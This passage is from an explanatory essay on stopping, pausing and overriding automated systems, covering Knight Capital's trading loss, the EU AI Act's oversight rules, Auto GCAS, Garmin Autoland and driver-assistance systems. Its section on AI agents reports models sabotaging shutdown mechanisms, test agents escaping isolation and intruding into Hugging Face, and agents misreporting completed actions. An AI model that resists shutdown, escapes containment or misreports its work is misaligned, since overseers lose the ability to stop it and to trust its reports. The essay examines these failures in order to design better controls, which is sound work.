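The staff had restored the old software, but incoming orders still carried the new flag. If the router spread its orders evenly, one in eight flagged orders started Power Peg before the staff removed the new software, and all of them did afterwards. The SEC did not say when the staff removed it, so it is unclear how much of the loss the removal caused.

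Removing the new code was a reasonable guess, because the trouble began on the first morning it was in use. But undoing a change helps only if the change caused the problem and the earlier state is still safe. At Knight, the cause was an incomplete change, and the earlier state had become dangerous because the orders were different. Installing the new code on the eighth server would have fixed the fault. The emails mentioned Power Peg, but staff did not use them to diagnose the problem.

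Searching for the cause while the router was still trading is harder to defend. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the router would have stopped the damage from growing even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Stop, pause, limit or go back

Knight's staff could have intervened in several ways, each of which depends on different conditions.

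| Intervention | What it needs to succeed | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | The system can reach a safe state quickly, and somebody decides in time | Operators at Three Mile Island switched off the last coolant pumps, and the top of the core dried out |
| Pause | The danger passes, or people remove its cause, before the system resumes | The trim switches on Lion Air 610 held off MCAS for only five seconds at a time |
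| Partial limit | The limit covers the harmful activity and takes effect without anyone having to notice | Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to the router |
| Return to an earlier version | The last change is the cause, and the earlier version is safe in present conditions | Knight's staff removed the new code from seven working servers |

A partial limit also requires a way to separate the harmful activity from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. A limit can also create a different problem, as when Spain's grid operators cut exports to calm power swings and thereby raised the voltage.

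### Why people hesitate to stop

People may put off a full stop because restarting is expensive. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that they then tend to let the process run or find unofficial ways around it. He wants designers to offer a temporary intervention that changes what the system does for a set time or a single case. The system stays active in the background and resumes by itself or at the press of a button.

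His main example is the emergency braking assistant in lorries. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it for a fixed period and signalled when it came back on would remove that risk.

The effect of restart costs can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, r the loss per minute if it is, t the extra minutes that staff would spend investigating while it runs, and C the cost of stopping and restarting it needlessly. Stopping at once is the better choice if:

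p · r · t > (1 − p) · C

Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so investigating for five minutes before stopping the system would lose about $50 million if there were a fault. If a needless stop would cost $5 million, staff should stop the system as soon as they think a fault is more than about 9 per cent likely. If it would cost $20 million, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. These two stop costs are invented, but in general a cheaper restart makes early stopping more sensible, and waiting for certainty is rarely right when losses mount this fast.

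Herrmann reasons from theory and examples and has not measured how often restart costs deter people. His temporary intervention suits the lorry because the problem ends when the car has merged, but after a timed pause at Knight, the router would have resumed the same faulty trades. A pause for a fault should therefore last until somebody deliberately ends it. Herrmann does recognise that if people keep making the same intervention, the system probably needs a permanent change. On Lion Air 610, where the crew repeatedly countered MCAS, that would have meant using the cut-out switches.

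### Stopping AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, web browsers and other companies' services. Anyone who stops one halfway has to work out what it has already done. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with AI coding agents, describes several ways this goes wrong. One agent returned to the same stalled step after a stop. Another reported an error for a change that had succeeded, which could lead the user to make the change twice. In a third case, a scheduled task kept running after reaching its cap.

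The study recommends that an agent list which actions it completed and which it cancelled, and show what it will repeat before it offers a "Continue" button. The agent should also distinguish restoring the conversation from restoring files or outside systems. The incidents come from public reports, so they illustrate the problems but do not show how common they are.

Rolling back an AI agent to an earlier version involves similar difficulties. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure that covers the agent's memory, tools, feature flags and work routing, as well as its instructions. Knight's staff restored the software but overlooked a flag. Some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be reversed, so the paper recommends that developers identify them in advance and control them more strictly.

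In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to stop AI agents without knowing whose they were. The agents came from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, run with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's disclosure, which Perez cites, Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity". OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test four days later.

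The intervention helped by ending the intrusion, but Hugging Face could act only on its own systems. The company that could switch off the agents at their source had not detected the attack. Perez argues that stopping agents therefore requires controls in several places, held by different organisations.

Those controls should not rely on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. He accepts that such tests are artificial and do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. He also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A model can act only through ordinary software, so people can stop it by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connections,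 whatever its output.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal requirement for a stop button. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk AI systems and obliges the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

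- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

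These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the timetable was a delay in the technical standards for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards for testing human oversight were still in development.

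### A button and the decision to press it

Perez objects that Article 14 requires a means of stopping a system but does not specify who may order a stop, on what evidence and with what expertise. Even a simple stop button can go unused because nobody decides to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

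The act addresses part of this objection. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk. Perez knows of this duty, but his point about evidence still holds, because a night-shift worker cannot tell from "reason to consider" which reading should make them act. The rules also give little guidance on when to restart the system.

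Knight's router illustrates the gap, although it was not an AI system of the kind the act covers. Staff could uninstall software from the servers, so they presumably could have disconnected the router too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes overseers' ability to act, which includes their authority, skill, willingness and understanding, from whether an intervention is feasible at an acceptable cost and risk. Knight's staff did not understand the fault and had no rule for acting without understanding it.

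Time also limits human intervention. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, suggest that people may need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. This is a rule of thumb, based partly on an alarm guideline that allows an operator six urgent alarms an hour. Knight lost an average of about $100 million every ten minutes, so an automatic limit would have been a better first defence than even a well-trained person with a stop button.

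The requirement on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that the act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Someone who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong output if they have 20 seconds to check it and no other source of information.

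Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the reason in cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms was mostly that nobody had the legal authority to act, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents it was mostly a lack of technical means. The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often stops fail, because a system stopped before it does harm is unlikely to enter a database of harms. Two language models classified the incidents, which adds to the uncertainty. The difference between the two groups is more useful, since it suggests that a stop button would do little about a deepfake that nobody has the authority to take down.

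### Testing whether people can work without the AI

Stopping an AI system is of limited use if the organisation cannot function without it. Some writers on AI safety therefore propose testing human fallback, the ability to keep essential work going when the AI is off. One version, aimed at chemical plants, would require a plant to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI. It would have to:

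- define in advance what triggers a switch-off, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control;
- name the operator who may order it without waiting for the AI specialists;
- set a target for regaining stable manual control, for instance 30 minutes, and measure the result in drills;
- bring the AI back as an adviser only, while people continue to run the plant and compare its advice with their own decisions.

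The case for such tests rests largely on Bainbridge's argument that skills fade when people stop using them. A plant can have a written plan to "switch to manual" even if its junior staff have never done so. A one-hour drill with the best crew tests only that crew, while a 72-hour test covers six 12-hour shifts and exposes shortages of staff as well as skill. There is still little direct evidence from plants that use AI, and the 72-hour figure is a judgement.

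Drills carry risks too. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A chemical plant would be wiser to begin its drills in a simulator, then switch off the AI on one unit at a time, with the independent safety shutdown systems still working.

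Some automated work also can't be done manually. Nobody could send orders to exchanges by hand as fast as Knight's router did, so a 72-hour test of manual trading would be pointless. A broker could instead test how quickly staff can disconnect the router, find out which orders it has already filled and send the remaining customers' orders through another firm. A realistic drill would have to start with an ambiguous warning, because Knight's staff had to decide whether to disconnect before they knew what was wrong.

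## Auto GCAS and Garmin Autoland: two ways to rescue a pilot

Two systems now in service can take control of an aircraft when its pilot has fainted. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter away from the ground and returns control to the pilot within seconds. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for light and business aircraft, selects an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines.

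### A recovery at the last safe moment

Three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a working aircraft flies into the ground, as Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Some of these pilots are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Others have lost consciousness. In a turn at 8 G, a pilot's body weighs eight times as much as usual, and blood drains from the brain.

Older systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why this was not enough. False alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly. Auto GCAS therefore flies the recovery itself:

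1. The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a profile of the ground ahead, taken from a stored terrain map. GPS supplies the aircraft's position.
3. As the margin shrinks, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G.
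5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

Unlike the envelope protection on Air France 447's A330, which limits a pilot's commands all the time, Auto GCAS does nothing in ordinary flying.

The height needed for a recovery depends on speed and on how steep the dive is. If an aircraft dives at angle γ and speed v, and pulls up at a steady n G without changing speed, it loses this much height before it is level:

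height lost = (v² / g) · ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula follows from the rate at which the flight path turns upwards, g(n − cos γ)/v radians per second, and the rate at which the aircraft descends, v sin γ.

In a 45-degree dive at 650 knots (334 metres per second), pulling out at 5 G takes about 805 metres of height. Rolling upright first might take another second, during which the aircraft would fall another 236 metres. At half the speed, the pull-out would take a quarter of the height.

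### Why the order of the requirements makes it act late

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements and ranked them. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, sets them out:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation without the system stepping in.
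3. **Prevent collisions.**

F-16 pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and non-interference ranks above preventing collisions in Auto GCAS. The system therefore has to wait until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. If preventing collisions came first, the safest design would pull up as soon as the ground came close.

To find that moment, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team used time and found that one equation for acceptable timing worked for all aircraft.

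Lyons and colleagues call the resulting window the nuisance budget. It opens when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature, and it closes when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. If the window is 1.5 seconds long, the computer will annoy pilots by starting the recovery three seconds before it closes, and will be too late to save them if it waits until after. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 118 metres of height every half-second.

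The designers also accepted, in choosing this ranking, that the system would not prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the ground collisions in the historical record.

### An unconscious student at 650 knots

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising air combat over the south-western United States. He rolled into a turn of more than 8 G while watching his instructor's aircraft. He recalls in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that his vision usually narrowed gradually under such forces, but that day he lost consciousness without warning.

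The unconscious pilot's F-16 dived, and the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called "recover" over the radio several times without a response. Auto GCAS began its recovery at about 8,700 feet (2,650 metres) and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The aircraft rolled upright and pulled up, but fell below 4,400 feet before it climbed.

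Ocho woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. The automatic recovery was already under way, and his pull made it sharper. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft. They worked it out afterwards from the recording of the head-up display.

Ocho probably could not have recovered without help, though the margin is smaller than the word "saved" suggests. A pilot who pulls harder than 5 G needs less height. In the illustrative 45-degree dive, an 8-G pull uses 467 metres instead of 805, so a pilot could start about 1.4 seconds after the computer and still clear the ground. But Ocho had been unconscious, needed a second to understand what he saw, and would also have had to roll the aircraft upright.

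### Thirteen pilots saved, and some crashes it did not prevent

Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, which gives the highest published count. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Both pages are undated, so the true figure may be higher. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, but by July 2020 AFRL had already counted 11 pilots saved.

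The flight tests also suggest that the system is reliable. By 2010 it had made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If it failed on average once in 560 attempts, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing that many without a failure. However, the engineers chose the test conditions, and a pilot in trouble may face different ones.

One weakness of Auto GCAS is that it cannot move the throttle. The Aviationist's *F-16’s automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015), based on an article by the Air Force flight surgeon Rocky Jedick, explains that an aircraft with its engine at idle soon loses the speed it needs to manoeuvre. In other cases the best recovery requires less power. The system can only notify the pilot that the throttle setting prevents a recovery, which does not help an unconscious pilot.

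Jedick also mentions the death of Captain William DuBois in an F-16 crash after the Air Force had installed the system, as a reminder that it cannot prevent every such crash. The system may also have failed to prevent a fatal crash in Michigan's Hiawatha National Forest in 2020. According to the U.S. Air Force's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, investigators blamed the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation and named degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor. Auto GCAS depends on GPS, but the crash counts as a failure of the system only if the aircraft had a working one, and the stated causes do not establish whether it did.

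Far more pilots probably died because they had no such system. Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an accident analysis. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

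Some air forces are still waiting for Auto GCAS. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, before its fleet had received the system. The older aircraft have analogue flight computers that need converting first, and the programme's completion has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US Navy plans to start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

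### Persuading pilots to leave it on

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it saves only those who accept it, and at first many did not. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from an air safety conference, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite the lives the system might save.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to find out why they had come to trust Auto GCAS. The main reason was the lack of false alarms. The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work repeatedly, because the arrowheads let them anticipate a recovery, and because they would have made the same wings-level 5-G pull themselves.

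This is good evidence of what test pilots valued, but it says less about pilots in general. Test pilots understand the equipment unusually well, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that had developed or tested the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore studied Air Force F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, which was planned to run for several years.

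Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. A pilot who believes it will always pull the aircraft up may fly lower or more aggressively, and the arrowheads make this easier because they show how much margin is left. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not report any pilot doing it. The system was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it. If they don't, the 98 per cent estimate no longer applies, because it comes from accidents in which pilots had no automatic protection.

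### A button for pilots who know they are disoriented

A disoriented pilot may be fully awake but not know which way is up. In cloud or darkness, the inner ear can make a steep bank feel like level flight. The same F-16 upgrade included the Pilot-Activated Recovery System (PARS) for pilots who realise that something is wrong.

Jedick tried it from the back of an F-16. The pilot rolled the jet upside down at about 20,000 feet, entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button. The computer rolled the aircraft through 180 degrees and pulled up at 5 G until it was straight and level. The second demonstration began with the nose 30 to 40 degrees above the horizon. The computer controlled the roll and let the nose fall until the aircraft was level.

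PARS helps only pilots who recognise their disorientation and can still reach the button, but it helps them early, at a safe height. If a pilot has not noticed the disorientation or cannot act, Auto GCAS should still intervene at the last moment, when the aircraft nears the ground.

The French Rafale fighter has a similar button, which puts the aircraft into a 5-degree climb at 350 knots, according to Code7700, an aviation training site. Like the other button, it does not commit the pilot to a destination. It differs slightly from only levelling the wings, because a climb takes the aircraft away from the ground while the pilot recovers.

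### How Garmin Autoland flies the rest of the journey

The crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart inspired Garmin's Autoland, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service whose reporting is the fullest account of the system. In October 1999 Stewart's chartered Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with both pilots unresponsive before it crashed in South Dakota. All six people on board died, and levelling the wings would not have saved them. Garmin began flight tests of Autoland in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in 2016 and received certification in 2020.

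A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time. It can also start after a loss of cabin pressure. The aircraft makes an automatic emergency descent to 15,000 feet, where the air is thicker, and the landing sequence begins if the pilots do not intervene, according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

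Garmin Autoland first holds the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it selects an airport. It compares airports by fixed features, such as runway length and width, and by wind and rain data received over data links. Autoland then flies the approach, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, keeps to the centre of the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

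On the way, a synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation" and gives the aircraft's call sign, position, chosen runway and expected time to landing. It broadcasts on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and on the airport's own frequency. Passengers can talk to controllers through a touchscreen. A pilot can cancel Autoland at any point by disconnecting the autopilot. Garmin designed the touchscreen partly to keep frightened passengers' hands away from the disconnect button and the flight controls.

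Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but they carry two or three copies of critical equipment and use suitably equipped airports. Garmin judged that meeting the full requirements would make its system too expensive for small aircraft. It persuaded regulators to relax some of them because Autoland was for emergencies in which nobody could fly the aircraft. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, calls such an emergency "post-catastrophic". An Autoland system that crashed once in 1,000 landings would be unacceptable for routine use by a healthy crew, but it would still rescue nearly everyone whose pilot had died. Garmin has not disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed.

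### 20 December 2025: the pilots were awake

Garmin Autoland was first used from start to finish in an emergency on 20 December 2025, aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop. The plane, operated by Buffalo River Aviation, took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure.

The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The automatic descent began, Autoland engaged, and the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. At 2:05 p.m. the aircraft was level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles (46 km) from the airport, according to the flight data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*. The tower was already clearing other aircraft out of the way.

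Controllers heard the synthetic voice report an incapacitated pilot and treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. They cleared it to land on any runway, in case someone on board could hear. It circled down, landed at about 2:20 p.m. and stopped on the runway. Two people climbed out with their bags and talked to a firefighter, and nobody needed treatment. Controllers expected the airport to stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes.

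The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, then explained that neither pilot had been incapacitated. According to his statement, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the crew left the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why pressurization had failed. He also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

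Other evidence partly confirms this account. Another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone report a loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. In a recording by the podcaster Max Trescott, who was flying nearby, one of the King Air's pilots says they could talk only on that frequency. Somebody else on the radio adds that the pilots could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland. This would explain why the tower never heard from them.

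It does not confirm their reasons, and the operator benefits from presenting the decision as deliberate. The FAA opened an investigation, and the NTSB gathered information to decide whether to open its own. Neither appears to have published findings.

If the account is right, the automatic intervention probably made little difference to the outcome, because two trained pilots with oxygen had a good chance of landing by themselves. *Autoland in Practice*, by the flight training company BGS, notes that King Air pilots rehearse the emergency descent in simulators until it becomes instinctive. It also puts the time of useful consciousness without oxygen at 25,000 feet at three to five minutes, enough for the crew to put on their masks. But flying by hand in ice and cloud would have added work and chances for error. Leaving Autoland on was a reasonable choice given the information the crew had,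 even though the flight manual supplement limited its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. US rules let the pilot in command depart from other rules as far as an emergency requires.

### Four questions that separate stabilising from taking over

Auto GCAS stabilises an aircraft, while Autoland takes over a flight. Four questions test this difference better than the length of time the machine is in control, which is a poor guide because a machine can do a great deal in a few seconds.

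| | Auto GCAS | PARS | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal? | The pilot, apart from missing the ground | The pilot, who asks for level flight | The system, which selects the airport |
| How much of the task does the machine assume? | Roll and pitch, without the throttle | Roll and pitch, without the throttle | All of the flying, the radio and the stop on the runway |
| When does control return? | As soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground | As soon as the aircraft is level | After landing, unless a pilot cancels |
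| Can the person refuse? | Yes, by overriding it or switching it off beforehand | Yes, by not pressing the button | Yes, by cancelling it |

The most important difference is that Auto GCAS leaves the goal of the flight to the pilot, while Autoland chooses it. An F-16 pilot who wakes after an automatic recovery can carry on with the exercise, fly home or land somewhere else. Autoland has to pick a runway because an unconscious pilot cannot, and the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. Taking over is therefore the right response when the pilot may be impaired for longer than the fuel lasts. Auto GCAS would have kept Stewart's Learjet from hitting the ground only while its engines had power.

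A conscious pilot can refuse any of these systems, so the right to refuse does not distinguish them, but it does help determine who is responsible for the result. A pilot who loses consciousness can only have refused in advance, by switching Auto GCAS off or not buying Autoland.

The King Air case is hard to classify because the pilots could have refused Autoland and chose not to. Judged by goal, extent and return, Autoland still took over. It selected the airport, did all the flying and would have kept control until the engines stopped. AVBrief describes the flight as already bound for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, so the pilots may have lost nothing by letting the system choose the airport.

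By consenting, the pilots became supervisors again, with the difficulties that Bainbridge described. They needed to know what the system would do if the landing went badly. Autoland cannot perform a go-around (break off an approach and try again), and the flight manual supplement does not mention this limitation. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it, realise that the system would continue, cancel Autoland and climb away in the last seconds of the flight.

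They also had poor options when they consented. They could keep everything or cancel everything, but they could not keep the automatic flying and take back the radio. The aircraft received the same input from consenting pilots as from unconscious ones, since in both cases nobody cancelled, and this led to the false report of incapacitation.

Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer than sharing it, because it leaves fewer chances for miscommunication between people and machines. A partly automated landing could lead to a sudden handover close to the ground. But letting pilots use the radio would avoid most of that risk, because the system would still do all the flying. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, and the company intends to look for improvements as more activations occur.

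Dietrich also holds that only people or organisations of people can be accountable. The Air Current points out that if the landing had failed, the crew would almost certainly have taken the blame for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. It would have been fair to blame them for leaving it on, but not for how it was designed. Pilots have faced similar criticism for using the whole-aircraft parachute on Cirrus light aircraft when they might have landed normally. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and its use has become ordinary.

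### What a false rescue costs, and a missed one

An automatic rescue can go wrong by acting on a capable pilot or by failing to act for an incapable one. Let p be the probability that the pilot is incapable, M the cost of a missed rescue and F the cost of a false one. The machine should act if:

p · M > (1 − p) · F

This is the same comparison as the one for stopping Knight's router, but here both costs depend on how well the machine flies. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 units. The following probabilities are invented:

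| Who is flying | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| An incapable pilot | 90 per cent |
| The automatic system | 1 per cent |
| A capable pilot in the same emergency | 0.1 per cent |

Failing to act for an incapable pilot adds 89 percentage points of risk, so M is 890 units. Taking over from a capable one adds 0.9 points, or 9 units, and closing an airport and misleading controllers adds one more, so F is 10. The machine should act as soon as p exceeds 10/900, or about 1.1 per cent. A system like Autoland should therefore start on fairly weak evidence of incapacity, even if it sometimes takes over from capable pilots.

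The same reasoning supports waiting in a fighter. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 steep dives, one pilot is unconscious. Five seconds before the last safe moment, everyone is still diving, so p is 1 in 10,000. If a missed rescue does 1,000 units of harm and a spoiled practice attack does 1, acting then would prevent an expected 0.1 units of harm and cause about 1. By the last safe moment, 9,998 pilots have pulled up. One of the two still diving is unconscious, so p is a half and acting is clearly right. Waiting gives the computer better evidence of whether the pilot is unconscious, without a camera or a heart monitor.

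False rescues also make the system miss real emergencies, because annoyed pilots switch it off. Suppose a version of Auto GCAS that intervened sooner could prevent 99.5 per cent of ground collisions, but 5 per cent of pilots turned it off (both figures are invented). It would prevent about 94.5 per cent overall. The version that waits longer would save more lives, because it would prevent 98 per cent if everyone left it on. This is the best argument for ranking non-interference above preventing collisions.

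Autoland cannot wait as long after a loss of pressure, since pilots without oxygen soon become unable to help themselves. Garmin can instead reduce the harm done by a false rescue, by adding a button for pilots to confirm that they are awake and want the landing to continue. The aircraft would then broadcast that information and let the pilots use the radio again.

For the King Air's crew, the formula depended on Autoland's true chance of crashing, which they could not know. If ice, cloud and an unexplained fault had raised their own chance of crashing from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the system would have been safer at 1 per cent, even with both pilots fully alert. If its true figure was 5 per cent, they should have cancelled it. Garmin's 2020 certification rested on extensive flight tests, but there was little evidence from emergencies in service. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft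 Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and the King Air's was still the only recorded activation in service. One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of getting its first landing right.

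## Impaired drivers: warning, steering correction, stopping the car or driving on

Unlike an aircraft, a car with an impaired driver can stop within a few hundred metres. But stopping on a motorway is dangerous, and most cars cannot yet drive themselves somewhere safer.

Suppose a driver dozes off at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and the car starts to drift at an angle of 1 degree, moving sideways at about half a metre per second. If its wheels are 0.9 metres from the lane marking, it leaves the lane in 1.7 seconds. A drunk driver might stay awake but react late for the whole journey, and an unconscious driver will not react at all.

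| Response | What the car must detect | Whom it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Signs of drowsiness, or a wheel near the lane marking | A driver who can still act | The driver sleeps through it, or wakes and carries on |
| Correct the steering or brake | Lane markings, or an obstacle ahead | A driver with a brief lapse | The driver is just as impaired a minute later |
| Stop the car | A driver who no longer responds | An unconscious driver | The car becomes an obstacle in a live lane |
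| Drive on | Everything on the road ahead | Any impaired driver | Few cars can do it without a supervisor |

A false warning does little harm, because the driver still does all the driving. A chime can wake a dozing driver, but it cannot make a drunk driver react faster.

Lane-keeping assistance turns the wheel slightly to bring the car back into its lane. It has to detect the lane markings but not the reason for the drift, so it avoids the difficult task of diagnosing the driver. Automatic emergency braking has the same advantage, but it acts late. Some systems brake only when a collision is about 0.8 seconds away. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car is then 24 metres from a stationary vehicle, and full braking only cuts the speed at impact to about 84 km/h. Acting late avoids needless braking and means that few drivers come to rely on the system.

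US rules will require stronger automatic emergency braking, but perhaps later than planned. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), an article on the motoring site The Drive, reports that in November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The standard covers braking for vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h. The agency's head said the technology had progressed less than expected. A road safety group called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the same government was hurrying to put driverless cars, which also use automatic braking, on the roads.

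Several car makers sell systems that stop the car. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, responds when the driver stops steering. It sounds warnings and jerks the brakes to rouse the driver, then switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a halt. Newer versions can also move towards the edge of the road if the traffic allows. The warnings and braking also test whether the driver can respond, since somebody who ignores both probably cannot. The system can therefore identify an unconscious driver much more easily than a drunk one, who will usually touch the wheel when warned.

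An emergency stop can leave an impaired driver in a live lane, like the Honda in San Antonio. This is still better than leaving the road at full speed, but a false detection would needlessly stop a capable driver in traffic.

Driving on would solve this problem. Waymo's taxis already carry passengers who may be drunk or asleep, but most driver assistance systems in private cars need an alert driver to supervise them. Even a car that could drive itself would need a suitable destination, because a driver who has had a stroke needs to go to a hospital rather than home. Auto GCAS and Autoland differ in who chooses the goal, and the same distinction applies here. Stopping the car and driving on both take over the journey, while correcting the steering only stabilises the car.

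### How a car can tell that a driver is impaired

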